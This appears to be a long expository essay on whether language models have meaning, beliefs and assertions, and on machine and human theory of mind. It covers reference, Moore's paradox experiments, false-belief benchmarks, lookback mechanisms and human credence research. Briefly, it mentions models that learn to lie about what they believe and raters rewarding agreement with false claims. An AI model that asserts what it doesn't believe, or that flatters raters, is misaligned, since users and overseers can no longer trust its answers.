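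Kripke held that to borrow a name, a speaker must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch replies that a model's design can replace this intention, because developers build models to continue the patterns of past use. Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to borrow a reference. These replies work better for a name like "Paris" than for an ambiguous word like "bat", because repeating the word doesn't settle which meaning it has.

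To support the premise about language models, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the software converts "bat" into the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket. But this is true only of the vector that enters the network. In later layers, "bat" can have different activations after "the zookeeper said" than after "the batsman said". Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that these activations distinguish two patterns of text, not two kinds of thing. They note that the same sort of network can process brain scans or protein sequences, and argue that nothing in the network indicates which kind of data it is processing.

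They say chatbots are useful because readers supply the meaning. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like an English sentence, we could read it, but the ant would have said nothing. Similarly, they say, when a model answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, we assume that "bat" means the animal because that reading is more likely to teach us something. But ants' trails don't regularly give correct answers to our questions. To explain why models do, we have to say that their outputs carry information about bats, and that can be part of an externalist account of what the outputs mean.

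### Names that nobody had used

A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare, although the photocopier has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether a model's text could have derivative meaning of this kind even when its sentences are new. Suppose a simple program takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another from its data. The result, "Plato was born in 1564", is false but meaningful, because its words come from meaningful text and the program reliably preserves the sentence's structure. Lederman and Mahowald think language models do something similar, since they produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

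Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistical patterns. If the people who wrote the training text had used English grammar with completely different meanings, the model would have learned the same weights. The same reasoning seems to imply that photocopies have no meaning, since a photocopier would make the same copies whatever the words meant. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meanings.

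New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Reign of Terror and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text if nobody had used it for him. A model could also draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts, which didn't exist before. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether somebody else's intentions could give such names their reference.

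| Whose intentions | Objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers during training | Models without this training could probably do the task well enough |
| The model's builders | They might have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are |
| The user | A random process could have produced the same prompt by chance |
| The reader | If a frog's croak before rain sounded like "rain", listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the croak wouldn't be a word |

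If the model has beliefs, desires and intentions of its own, it can introduce a name as people do, so its new names pose no puzzle. Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that models have these attitudes, at least as interpretationists understand them. They also have some sympathy for the view that the new names don't refer to anything. A critic could instead treat a new name such as "Marion Starlight" as short for "the person described here", where every word has an inherited meaning. But the critic would then have to explain what makes the name short for that phrase if nobody intended it to be.

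### Whether a model's states aim at truth

Meaning alone doesn't make something a belief, since the words on a photocopy have meaning but aren't beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, therefore grant that a model's internal states represent the world and ask what would make them beliefs. They answer that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. If a man falsely believes that he is the head chef at a French restaurant, his belief is defective even if it gives him confidence in the kitchen, whereas imagining the same thing would not be defective just because it is false.

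They use this standard to argue that a model with only pretraining has no beliefs.

*A state is a belief only if being false is enough to make it defective.* Philosophers disagree about this. The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman distinguishes three positions: that belief has no norms; that it has a norm only in a trivial or conceptual sense, perhaps as bishops in chess move diagonally by definition; and that it has a norm in some stronger sense. She argues that if belief has a norm in either sense, language models can't have beliefs or intentions, given their structure. Someone who thinks belief has no norms can reject the argument at this point.

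*A state in a pretrained model is defective only if it makes the model worse at matching its training text.* Levinstein and Herrmann, who tested early truth probes, answer a similar argument by saying that tracking the truth can be a means to another goal. An investor who cares only about profit still has beliefs about companies, because those beliefs help her make money. Similarly, tracking the truth may help a model predict text.

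Hofweber and colleagues accept that true representations may help a model predict text. But if a simpler, false picture of the world predicted the text better, it would be doing what it was supposed to do. An investor's belief about a company, by contrast, is defective if it is false, even if it makes her rich. This is a real difference, but the argument may also rule out belief in people. Natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors to reproduce, and some false beliefs may have done that. If truth can still be the standard for human beliefs, it can also become the standard for a state that originated as a means to some other end.

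The conclusion covers only pretrained models, but most people use models with further training. Hofweber and colleagues think that rewarding truthful answers can give a model's states a new function, and so give the model beliefs. They suggest that a camera, or text that developers had selected for being true, could do the same. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do.

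Human raters reward what they believe to be true. If most raters think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model will get higher ratings for agreeing with them. Training can avoid this difficulty only in subjects such as mathematics, where someone can check the answers. Still, people also learn a great deal from teachers who are sometimes wrong, so an imperfect connection to the truth doesn't rule out belief. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) instead accepts that models are cut off from the facts and bases truth on public dialogue between models and people. But people and models could agree that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and still be wrong.

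A model that has to be truthful also has a reason to be consistent. The internet contradicts itself, so a model that only had to match it would not need consistent states, but the world contains no contradictions. For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues define the credence in a proposition p by asking "Is it the case that p?":

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

One definition of a model's credence in a proposition p is as(p)/(as(p) + ds(p)), where as(p) is the total probability of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes" and "sure", and ds(p) is the total for all the ways of disagreeing. If a model agrees with probability 0.48, disagrees with probability 0.12 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.48/0.60, or 0.8. This definition doesn't work for a model that has learned to lie, because it may say yes to something it doesn't believe.

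### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed a puzzle that arises from the connection between saying something and believing it. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it often rains without our knowing. Yet it is absurd to say. It is not absurd to say that it is raining and *Robin* doesn't believe it, or that it rained yesterday and I didn't believe it then.

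Epistemic logic explains part of this. Such a sentence has the form p ∧ ¬Bp, and in the earlier model of a nurse's beliefs, "the drawer is locked and she doesn't believe it" is true in the actual world. But in the system KD45, she can't believe this about herself:

1. Suppose that she believes p ∧ ¬Bp.
2. Then she believes p, and she also believes that she doesn't believe p.
3. By axiom 4, since she believes p, she believes that she believes it.
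4. So she believes a contradiction, which axiom D rules out.

The logic shows why a consistent person couldn't believe the sentence, but it has no operator for asserting. To explain why the sentence is absurd to *say*, we have to add that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. Reading the same words aloud from a worksheet isn't absurd, because the reader isn't presenting themselves as believing them.

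Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models grasp this. They used 200 propositions and 12 models, which were Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. The models judged whether statements by a speaker called Robin made sense. Overall, they accepted Moore's kind of sentence less often than ordinary ones ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and more often than contradictions ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't"). People rank the three in the same order.

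In every family, rewording the sentences or inserting other material did not make them more acceptable overall, so the models weren't only recognising a familiar string of words. In another test, a teacher asks students to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that." With reasoning turned on, the classroom setting raised acceptance by an average of 53 percentage points, compared with 6 for ordinary sentences. Acceptance fell by 4 points when Robin, in the same class, said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" without reading any of it.

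The researchers next tested whether these judgements came from reasoning about what Robin believes. They asked each model what Robin would say in 12 situations and, separately, which situations Robin might be in if Robin said a given sentence. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that something is true but believes it is false, like someone who has read a skywalk's safety report and still expects the glass to give way. Most models predicted that Robin would then say that the skywalk is not safe, rather than "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet when given that last sentence, they often identified this as Robin's situation.

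Such mismatches became more common with reasoning. When a model thought Robin would not use a Moorean sentence in a situation, it sometimes still accepted that situation as a possible explanation of one. Depending on the model family, this happened in 2 to 34% of these cases without reasoning and 27 to 58% with it. The Qwen models and Haiku also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

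That is plausible, although a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how it reaches its answer, and larger proprietary models may do better. People might also show some mismatch, because someone who hears a very odd remark has to look for an explanation they would never have predicted.

These experiments test how models interpret Robin's assertions, which leaves open whether models make assertions of their own. A chatbot that tells a user that Paris is in France and then says it has no beliefs comes close to a Moorean sentence. It may be wrong about itself, or it may have asserted nothing, much like Robin reading from the worksheet.

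### Whether belief requires consciousness

A model could meet every condition so far and still, some philosophers would say, believe nothing, because there is nothing it is like to be that model. One argument for this is:

1. *A belief is about something in its own right, and not only because somebody interprets it that way.* As an interpretationist, Dennett rejected this even for people.
2. *Only a conscious being has states of that kind.* The usual reply is that most human beliefs are unconscious at any given moment. The patient believed that his pills were in the cabinet while he was asleep.
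3. *Language models are not conscious.* Nobody has a generally accepted test for this, so the most that we can claim is that it is likely.
4. *So language models have no beliefs.*

The reply about unconscious beliefs shows that a person can believe something without experiencing anything at the time, but a believer may still have to be capable of consciousness. The patient can wake up, think about the cabinet and feel surprised when it is empty. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle held that an unconscious state is mental only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. His condition allows standing beliefs to count as mental but excludes every state of a system that is never conscious.

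People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, offer some support for the weaker view. They can often point to objects they say they can't see, so information about the objects guides their behaviour. Yet they usually say they are guessing, and we hesitate to say that they believe the object is there. But they also don't reach for the object unprompted or use its position in their plans, so a functionalist can explain our hesitation without mentioning consciousness.

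Lederman and Mahowald note that on many philosophical views, including interpretationism, spiders and fish have beliefs, and that interpretationists don't require a believer to be conscious. Someone who thinks fish are conscious won't take these examples to show that belief is possible without consciousness. For someone who is unsure, the force of the examples depends on whether learning that fish feel nothing would be a reason to stop saying that a fish believes there is food at the surface. Researchers can describe the behaviour with Schwitzgebel's term belief\*, but that leaves open whether a system with belief\* and no experience lacks anything that belief requires.

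## How machines work out what another person believes

A robot can help a mistaken patient only if it records his beliefs separately from the facts, whether or not it has beliefs of its own. Psychologists have a standard test of whether children can keep another person's beliefs separate from the facts.

### The false-belief task

In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child taking the test has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. A child who answers "in the box" has reported where the marble is, not where Sally thinks it is. A patient who sleeps while a nurse moves his pills would, like Sally, still believe they are where he last saw them.

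A program can pass the test with two rules. Whenever it learns that an object has moved, it updates its record of the world. If a person saw the move or heard about it, the program also updates its record of what that person believes.

| Event | Where the pills are | Where the patient thinks they are |
|---|---|---|
| The patient watches a nurse put the pills in the cabinet | cabinet | cabinet |
| He falls asleep and she moves them | drawer | cabinet |
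| His daughter wakes him and tells him | drawer | drawer |

A fair test also needs stories in which the person watches the move, because otherwise a program could pass by always naming the first location. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 192 variants in which the main character either sees the move or is away. People get 83% of the false-belief questions right.

*CogToM* (2026) also includes tasks about familiar containers with unexpected contents, and tasks about what one person thinks another believes. If the daughter tells the patient about the drawer while the nurse is out, the nurse will still think the patient believes the pills are in the cabinet. The number of beliefs to record grows quickly with each level. Four people have 4 beliefs about the pills, 12 beliefs about someone else's belief, and 36 at the next level.

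Language models' training data includes a great deal of writing about theory of mind tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models sometimes write in their reasoning that a story is a classic false-belief test, so they may be matching a familiar pattern. But recognition can't explain all the results, since reasoning also helped with modified tasks. Claude had a perfect score on 10 of 14 measures with reasoning and on 4 without it.

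A model can also answer questions correctly while misrecording what a character believes. *OmniToM* (2026) has models write out the characters' beliefs as well as answer questions about them. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but recorded that a character knew about an event she had missed. The models' accuracy at recording who had access to which information ranged from 56% to 75%.

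*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan actions that lead someone else to form a belief. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points higher than people, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's score did not differ reliably from theirs.

### Working back from actions to beliefs

In the Sally-Anne test, the story specifies what Sally saw, but an observer often has only a person's actions as evidence. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) proposed that people infer the beliefs and desires behind an action by assuming that others plan more or less rationally.

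In one example, a hungry student looks for lunch on a campus with two parking spaces for food trucks. From his office he can see the Korean truck in the near space. The far space, hidden behind a building, may hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and expected to find it there, although the Mexican truck never appears.

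Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, give this formula for a single action A:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

B stands for the student's beliefs before and after he looks around (B₀ and B₁), D for his desires, P for what he sees and S for the situation. From right to left, the factors are:

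- how probable his initial beliefs, his desires and the situation were before he acted
- how probable it is that he sees P in situation S, given his line of sight
- how he updates his beliefs on what he sees, which is by Bayes' theorem
- how probable the action is, given his updated beliefs and his desires

The last factor comes from treating the student as an agent in a POMDP, like the robot that searched for pills. He chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected value). The higher β is, the more reliably he chooses the best option.

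In a smaller example, suppose that only the Mexican truck could be behind the building, that eating at the Korean truck is worth 5 points to the student, and that he loses 2 points by checking behind the building. The observer considers three values the student might place on Mexican food and two credences he might have that the truck is there, and starts by treating all six combinations as equally likely. If Mexican food is worth 10 points to the student and his credence is 0.8, checking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 − 2 = 7 points, compared with 5 for going straight to the Korean truck. With β = 1, he checks with probability e⁷ / (e⁷ + e⁵), or 0.88.

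| Value of Mexican food | His credence that the truck is there | Value of checking | Probability that he checks | Observer's probability after he checks (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.8 | 19 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

When the student starts walking around the building, the probability that he prefers Mexican food rises from 0.67 to 0.93. The probability that he expected to find the truck rises only from 0.50 to 0.61, because a student who craves Mexican food but doubts that the truck is there is exactly as likely to check as one who mildly prefers it and expects the truck to be there.

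Background information can help distinguish these explanations. If the observer learns that the student read a notice that makes the low credence nine times as likely as the high one, the probability that he craves Mexican food rises from 0.58 to 0.67. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum make the same point about Harold, who finds the library locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have needed a book so badly that he went even though he thought it was unlikely to be open. If he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he may have come only to use the drop box.

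In the 2017 experiments, the model's correlation with people's ratings of 73 animated scenes was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were had a correlation of 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs. A simple rule based on the direction of movement, with ten weights fitted to the ratings, predicted the belief ratings as well as the full model did but was much worse on desires.

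A second experiment provides better evidence against such rules. People watched someone search for a food cart and had to work out where three carts they couldn't see were parked. The Bayesian model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement rule, even though the rule had 48 fitted weights. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same approach to model how people interpret sentences about what someone believes.

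The student in these experiments was a triangle on a screen, so there was no fact about what he believed. The results show that the model's interpretations of behaviour are similar to people's, but not how often either would be right about a real student.

### Preferences or mistakes

The ambiguity gets much worse without the assumption that people plan fairly rationally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner covers all the person's biases and errors, including those that come from false beliefs. Any pair of p and R for which p(R) = π explains the person's behaviour, where π is what the person would do in every situation.

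For any reward function at all, some planner makes this equation true. Suppose a patient goes to the cabinet every evening and takes his pills. These pairs all fit:

| What he values | How he plans |
|---|---|
| His health | Fairly well, with some lapses |
| Nothing | He does what he does regardless of what he values |
| Doing exactly what he does at each moment | Perfectly |
| Avoiding everything he does | He always picks the worst option |
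| The opposite of his health | Fairly well, with some lapses, but towards the opposite of what he values |

Watching him for longer can't help, because every pair predicts the same behaviour in every situation. When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help either.

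1. A program for any pair that fits also yields π, since it only has to apply p to R. So no such pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. The pairs in the second, third and fourth rows need only π and a few more lines of code, so they are among the simplest.
3. The last row takes the sensible explanation in the first and puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function, so it is about as simple as the sensible one.

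They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the simplest ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the planner would need to include that difference. They argue for this only informally. The second and third steps require only a programming language that can express the basic operations briefly, and the third is enough to show that preferences can't be inferred from behaviour and simplicity alone. A robot that accepted the explanation in the last row would predict the patient's behaviour perfectly, but it would hide his pills to help him.

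To exclude such explanations, an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and an observer can't learn them from behaviour alone. Baker and colleagues assume that β is positive, that people notice what is in their line of sight and update on it, that desires stay the same during one walk, and that every step has a small cost. Davidson's and Lewis's principles of charity serve the same purpose. People presumably share many such assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

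Assumptions like these can also be wrong. In five of the 78 scenes that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum designed, the student took a longer route than he needed to, whatever he believed or wanted. These scenes produced most of the largest differences between the model's inferences and people's. Other researchers build particular biases into their models, such as giving too little weight to the future, but then they have to know which biases a person has.

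### How a language model keeps track of two people

Language models can keep one character's beliefs apart from another's without being programmed to do so. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how three models do this, using simple stories. In one example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. According to an earlier version of the paper, Llama 3 70B answered 95.7% of such questions correctly.

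They call the mechanism they found a lookback, and it works rather like a cloakroom. The attendant pins one copy of a number to a coat and gives the other to its owner, and later matches the two to find the coat. In Llama 3 70B, the steps are:

1. *Number the items.* The activations for each name and object come to encode whether it was the first or second of its kind. Carla is the second character and the cup is the second object.
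2. *Bind them.* At the word "coffee", the model stores copies of Carla's number and the cup's number, together with a number marking coffee as the second drink.
3. *Find the match.* The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their numbers reach the last token of the prompt. The model finds the drink stored with the same numbers and retrieves "second drink".
4. *Fetch the word.* A few layers later, it uses "second drink" to retrieve "coffee".

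To test this account, the researchers ran the model on a second story and copied its activations for the last token into the run on the first story, one layer at a time. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, then Bob fills his bottle with water. The question is again about Carla's cup, so the right answer is "tea".

Copying a layer after the 56th made the model answer "tea", as expected if the copied activations already contained the word itself. Copying a layer between the 34th and the 52nd made it answer "beer". That answer is wrong for both questions, but the account predicts it, because the copied activations contained "first drink" and the first drink in the original story is beer. If the model had simply linked Carla to tea, there would be no reason for it to answer "beer".

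Some stories also specify who can see whom. If Carla cannot observe Bob, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what she believes is in his bottle. Prakash and colleagues took activations from a story in which Carla can observe Bob and copied them into one in which she can't, and the model named the drink. Copying only the sentence about who can see whom worked up to about layer 23, and copying only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those layers, they had to copy both. This fits a third lookback that matches two copies of a number, though they are less sure what information it retrieves.

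These are good causal tests, but most of the stories involve ignorance rather than false belief. Bob has no belief about Carla's cup, so the model doesn't have to store a wrong answer for him alongside the right one. The researchers also found the mechanism using BigToM, a set of stories that includes false beliefs. The same kind of binding would let a model remember who owns which drink, so it isn't specific to beliefs.

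A model may not need a separate store for each person's view. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) argues that models keep belief and reality apart by how they route information through one shared slot, and that they reuse this slot for beliefs about beliefs.

### Sensitivity to wording

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) used probes to compare how models represent the facts of a story and what a character believes about them. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. One set of probes was meant to detect whether a statement about the milk was true, and another whether it matched what Noor believed.

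The probes for the facts were almost perfect in nearly all of the 12 models and reached 95% accuracy even in the smallest. The probes for the character's beliefs reached only about 80% for Llama 2 13B and 60% for Pythia 12B. They also got worse when the researchers added ten random tokens or an unrelated statement, or specified that the question concerned the end of the story, although none of these changes affects what Noor believes. The probes for the facts stayed at around 95% or higher under the same changes.

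Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the models towards better answers, which raised the accuracy of Llama 2 13B's chat version on false-belief questions from 56% to 94%. The model evidently had much of the information it needed but often failed to use it. All 12 models date from 2023 or earlier, and accuracy generally rose with size and further training, so current models may be much less fragile.

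### Accepting a claim and accepting that someone believes it

Suppose a user tells a model, "I believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon," and then asks whether he believes it. The answer is yes, because he has just said so. A model that answers no because the wall is far too narrow to see has judged whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, included such questions in KaBLE, a 13,000-question benchmark. The models of the time often corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief. When the belief was false, they answered correctly 80.7% of the time if a third person held it and 54.4% if the user did. In the later journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% for users' true beliefs to 64.4% for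 false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

Those models are now old, and their mistakes probably came partly from how they interpreted the request. People often say "I believe the shop shuts at six" to make a cautious claim about the shop, and a helpful listener corrects the claim if it's wrong. "James believes the shop shuts at six" is more clearly about James, which may be why the models did better with it. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) varies the test with 18 verbs of belief and with instructions that require, permit or forbid fact-checking. As its title indicates, success depends on the phrasing. A model that succeeds with one phrasing and fails with another can presumably distinguish a question about what someone believes from a question about whether the belief is true, but doesn't always answer the one the user asked.

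In epistemic logic, p stands for a claim and Bp for someone's belief that p, and neither implies the other. Suppose a patient says he believes his tablets are aspirin, when they are warfarin. If a nursing robot accepts p, it will record the tablets as aspirin and may hand him two for a headache. If it rejects Bp, it won't foresee that he may take them for a headache himself. It should record that the tablets are warfarin and that he thinks they are aspirin, then tell him what they are.

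Acknowledging that someone holds a false belief is easy to confuse with correcting it, even in reports of this research. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* describes the models as having "failed to correct the false belief", but their mistake was correcting the belief instead of acknowledging that the person held it.

Although the robot has to store p and Bp separately, one can be evidence for the other. If a nurse who has just come from the bedside believes the pills are in the drawer, the robot should become more confident that they are. The sleeping patient's belief that they are in the cabinet shouldn't change the robot's confidence, because the robot knows he formed that belief before the nurse moved the pills.

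## Whether people hold beliefs of the kind these systems assume

The nursing robot may record that the patient thinks his pills are in the cabinet and is 80% sure of it. Recording this assumes that he had an opinion before anyone asked and that he holds it with a stable degree of confidence. Putting the figure into a Bayesian network also assumes that his degrees of confidence obey the rules of probability. The robot also treats all his beliefs, whether about pills or about God, as the same kind of state. There is evidence against each of these assumptions, though most have good defences.

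### Whether people store degrees of confidence

In *Uncertainty without all the doubt*, Norby uses "storage hypothesis" to mean the view that people have stable degrees of belief, which predict their judgements and decisions in many situations. The view requires only that people behave as if their brains stored these degrees as numbers. Norby argues that even this is false, because people's confidence depends on which possibilities they happen to think of.

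His example is Lot, who has a lottery ticket. With the ticket in mind, Lot says it is very likely, but not certain, that he won't be able to afford a new car. Later, having learned nothing new, he thinks about driving to work next year. The ticket doesn't occur to him, and he takes it for granted that he won't have a new car.

Confidence also depends on how a question describes an event. Most people give a higher probability to a student going to "State University, State A&M or some other college" than to the student going to college, and their separate estimates for the three cases add up to even more. Unusual examples can have the opposite effect. For example, buying a strawberry slicer, an oyster knife or some other utensil seems less likely than buying a kitchen utensil. In another experiment, people rated a bet on a die showing an even number as more likely to win than a bet on 1, 4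 or 6, and even those who correctly put both at 50% tended to do so.

Norby concludes that people store possibilities rather than credences. When someone has to make a decision, an unconscious process brings a few of these possibilities to mind, and the person divides their confidence among them. To predict what Lot will do, we would need to know how likely he is to think of his ticket.

An experiment by Norby and a colleague supports part of this. People learned that 90% of cartoon robots with a certain feature belonged to one category. They then saw ten such robots in a row and could win money by correctly answering whether all ten belonged to that category. The probability that all ten did was 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so "no" was the better answer, but most people said "yes". They were less likely to make this mistake if they had to think about all ten robots at once.

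We would also expect this result if people had no credences at all, which is roughly what the philosopher Richard Holton believes. He argues that human minds are too limited to track a probability for every possibility, so people settle on full beliefs, much as Bratman thought they settle on intentions. People who read that an animal is *probably* a dog and people who read that it is a dog think it about as likely to chew slippers, even though the first group remembers the word "probably". Holton thinks that when uncertainty matters, people keep two possibilities in mind and plan for both, often without any view about which is more likely.

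Holton also points to people's difficulty with explicit probabilities. Suppose that 1% of women have breast cancer, and that a mammogram is positive for 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Few doctors can work out the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Many more succeed when such a problem is stated in counts. In this case, of 1,000 women, 8 have cancer and a positive result, and 99 have a positive result without cancer, so the chance is 8/107, or about 7%. Holton argues that if people updated credences by Bayes' theorem, they should find the percentages easier, since the theorem uses them. But a written problem mostly tests arithmetic. Someone who fails it could still become suitably less confident that a shop is open when she sees that its lights are off.

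Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, think that credences must be real because Bayesian theories of decision and evidence are so successful. Their version of Lennertz's view, on which a credence is a belief about probability, seems to imply that some apparent disagreements aren't real. If a nurse who has seen a forecast believes that rain is likely, and a colleague who hasn't seen one believes that it isn't, each could be right about her own evidence. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that people should use their own current evidence to assess such beliefs, including other people's, so the nurse should regard her colleague's belief as false.

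In *Credence*, Moon and Jackson defend a similar view that doesn't require numbers. A young child can believe that Sally is probably at the mall and might be at home, and on their view these beliefs are credences. The philosopher David Christensen objected that someone can be 0.4 confident that Jocko cheated on a test without having any belief about objective probabilities. Moon and Jackson reply that hardly anyone is exactly 0.4 confident unless they know something like the rate of cheating in Jocko's group, in which case they would also believe there is a 40% chance he cheated.

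These accounts are compatible with much of Holton's evidence, since they treat credence as a kind of full belief. They don't answer Norby's objection, because people could construct a belief about probability on the spot as easily as they could construct a degree of confidence.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) offers a better answer to him. It proposes that the brain can't read off probabilities but can generate hypotheses, producing the more probable ones more often. Suppose someone glimpses a cloud of dots and has to judge how likely it is that there were more than 25. If the numbers that come to mind are 22, 26, 24, 23 and 27, two of the five are above 25, so she says 40%. Another time she might say 20% or 60%. She constructs each answer, but the process behind them is stable, and their long-run average could count as her credence. This works less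 well when describing the same event differently changes the average. A stored number can then represent her confidence only under one description of the event.

### Linda and the rules of probability

In the best-known test of coherence, people read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tried several versions:

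| Task | Participants | Favoured "feminist bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9 | 119 people | 82% |
| The same, but with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 people | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement's probability | 64 graduate students who had taken statistics | 36% |

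Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to people judging probability by resemblance, since Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. Some critics suspect that people take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. The third version makes that reading difficult, and the error was less common there but didn't disappear. Even doctors made the error 91% of the time on average in similar questions about patients' symptoms. One student, after accepting the rule, said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

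Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people can make this error while reasoning by the rules of probability. In their model, someone estimates how often an event happens by counting remembered cases, but misreads each case with a small probability d. If the correct figure is P, the average estimate is:

(1 − 2d)P + d

With d at 0.1, a true probability of 0.9 gives an average estimate of 0.82, and a true probability of 0.02 gives about 0.12. This matches people's tendency to avoid extreme probabilities. Individual estimates also vary around the average, so they will often rank two events with nearly equal probabilities in the wrong order. Suppose someone remembers 100 women like Linda, of whom 5 are bank tellers and 4 are feminist bank tellers. With the same d, she will give feminist bank tellers the higher estimate almost 40% of the time.

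The model also predicts that some errors cancel. Probability theory requires P(A) + P(B) to equal P(A and B) + P(A or B).

| Event | Correct probability | Average estimate if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Cloudy | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| Cold and cloudy | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Cold or cloudy | 0.8 | 0.74 |

Three of the four estimates are wrong, but the first two add up to 1.16, and so do the last two. When 83 people made judgements like these about Irish weather, the two sums differed by an average of only 0.66 points on a 100-point scale. Yet 49% of the "and" judgements broke the rules of probability.

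A simple rule of thumb could produce errors that cancel this well, although Costello and Watts think rules of thumb are unlikely to do so. Suppose people put "cold and cloudy" slightly above the lower of the two separate estimates, at 0.55, and "cold or cloudy" equally far below the higher one, at 0.65. These add up to 1.2, which again matches the sum of the separate estimates. In a second experiment, the same comparison was off by 3.9 points and a similar one by 3.8 points in the opposite direction, so the combined average of −0.01 that Costello and Watts report is closer to zero than either result.

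Their model also can't produce the 85% error rate reported for the Linda problem. If noise affects both estimates equally, the wrong order can occur at most half the time. They reply that features of the original task inflated the figure, and that better-controlled experiments usually find rates between 10% and 50%.

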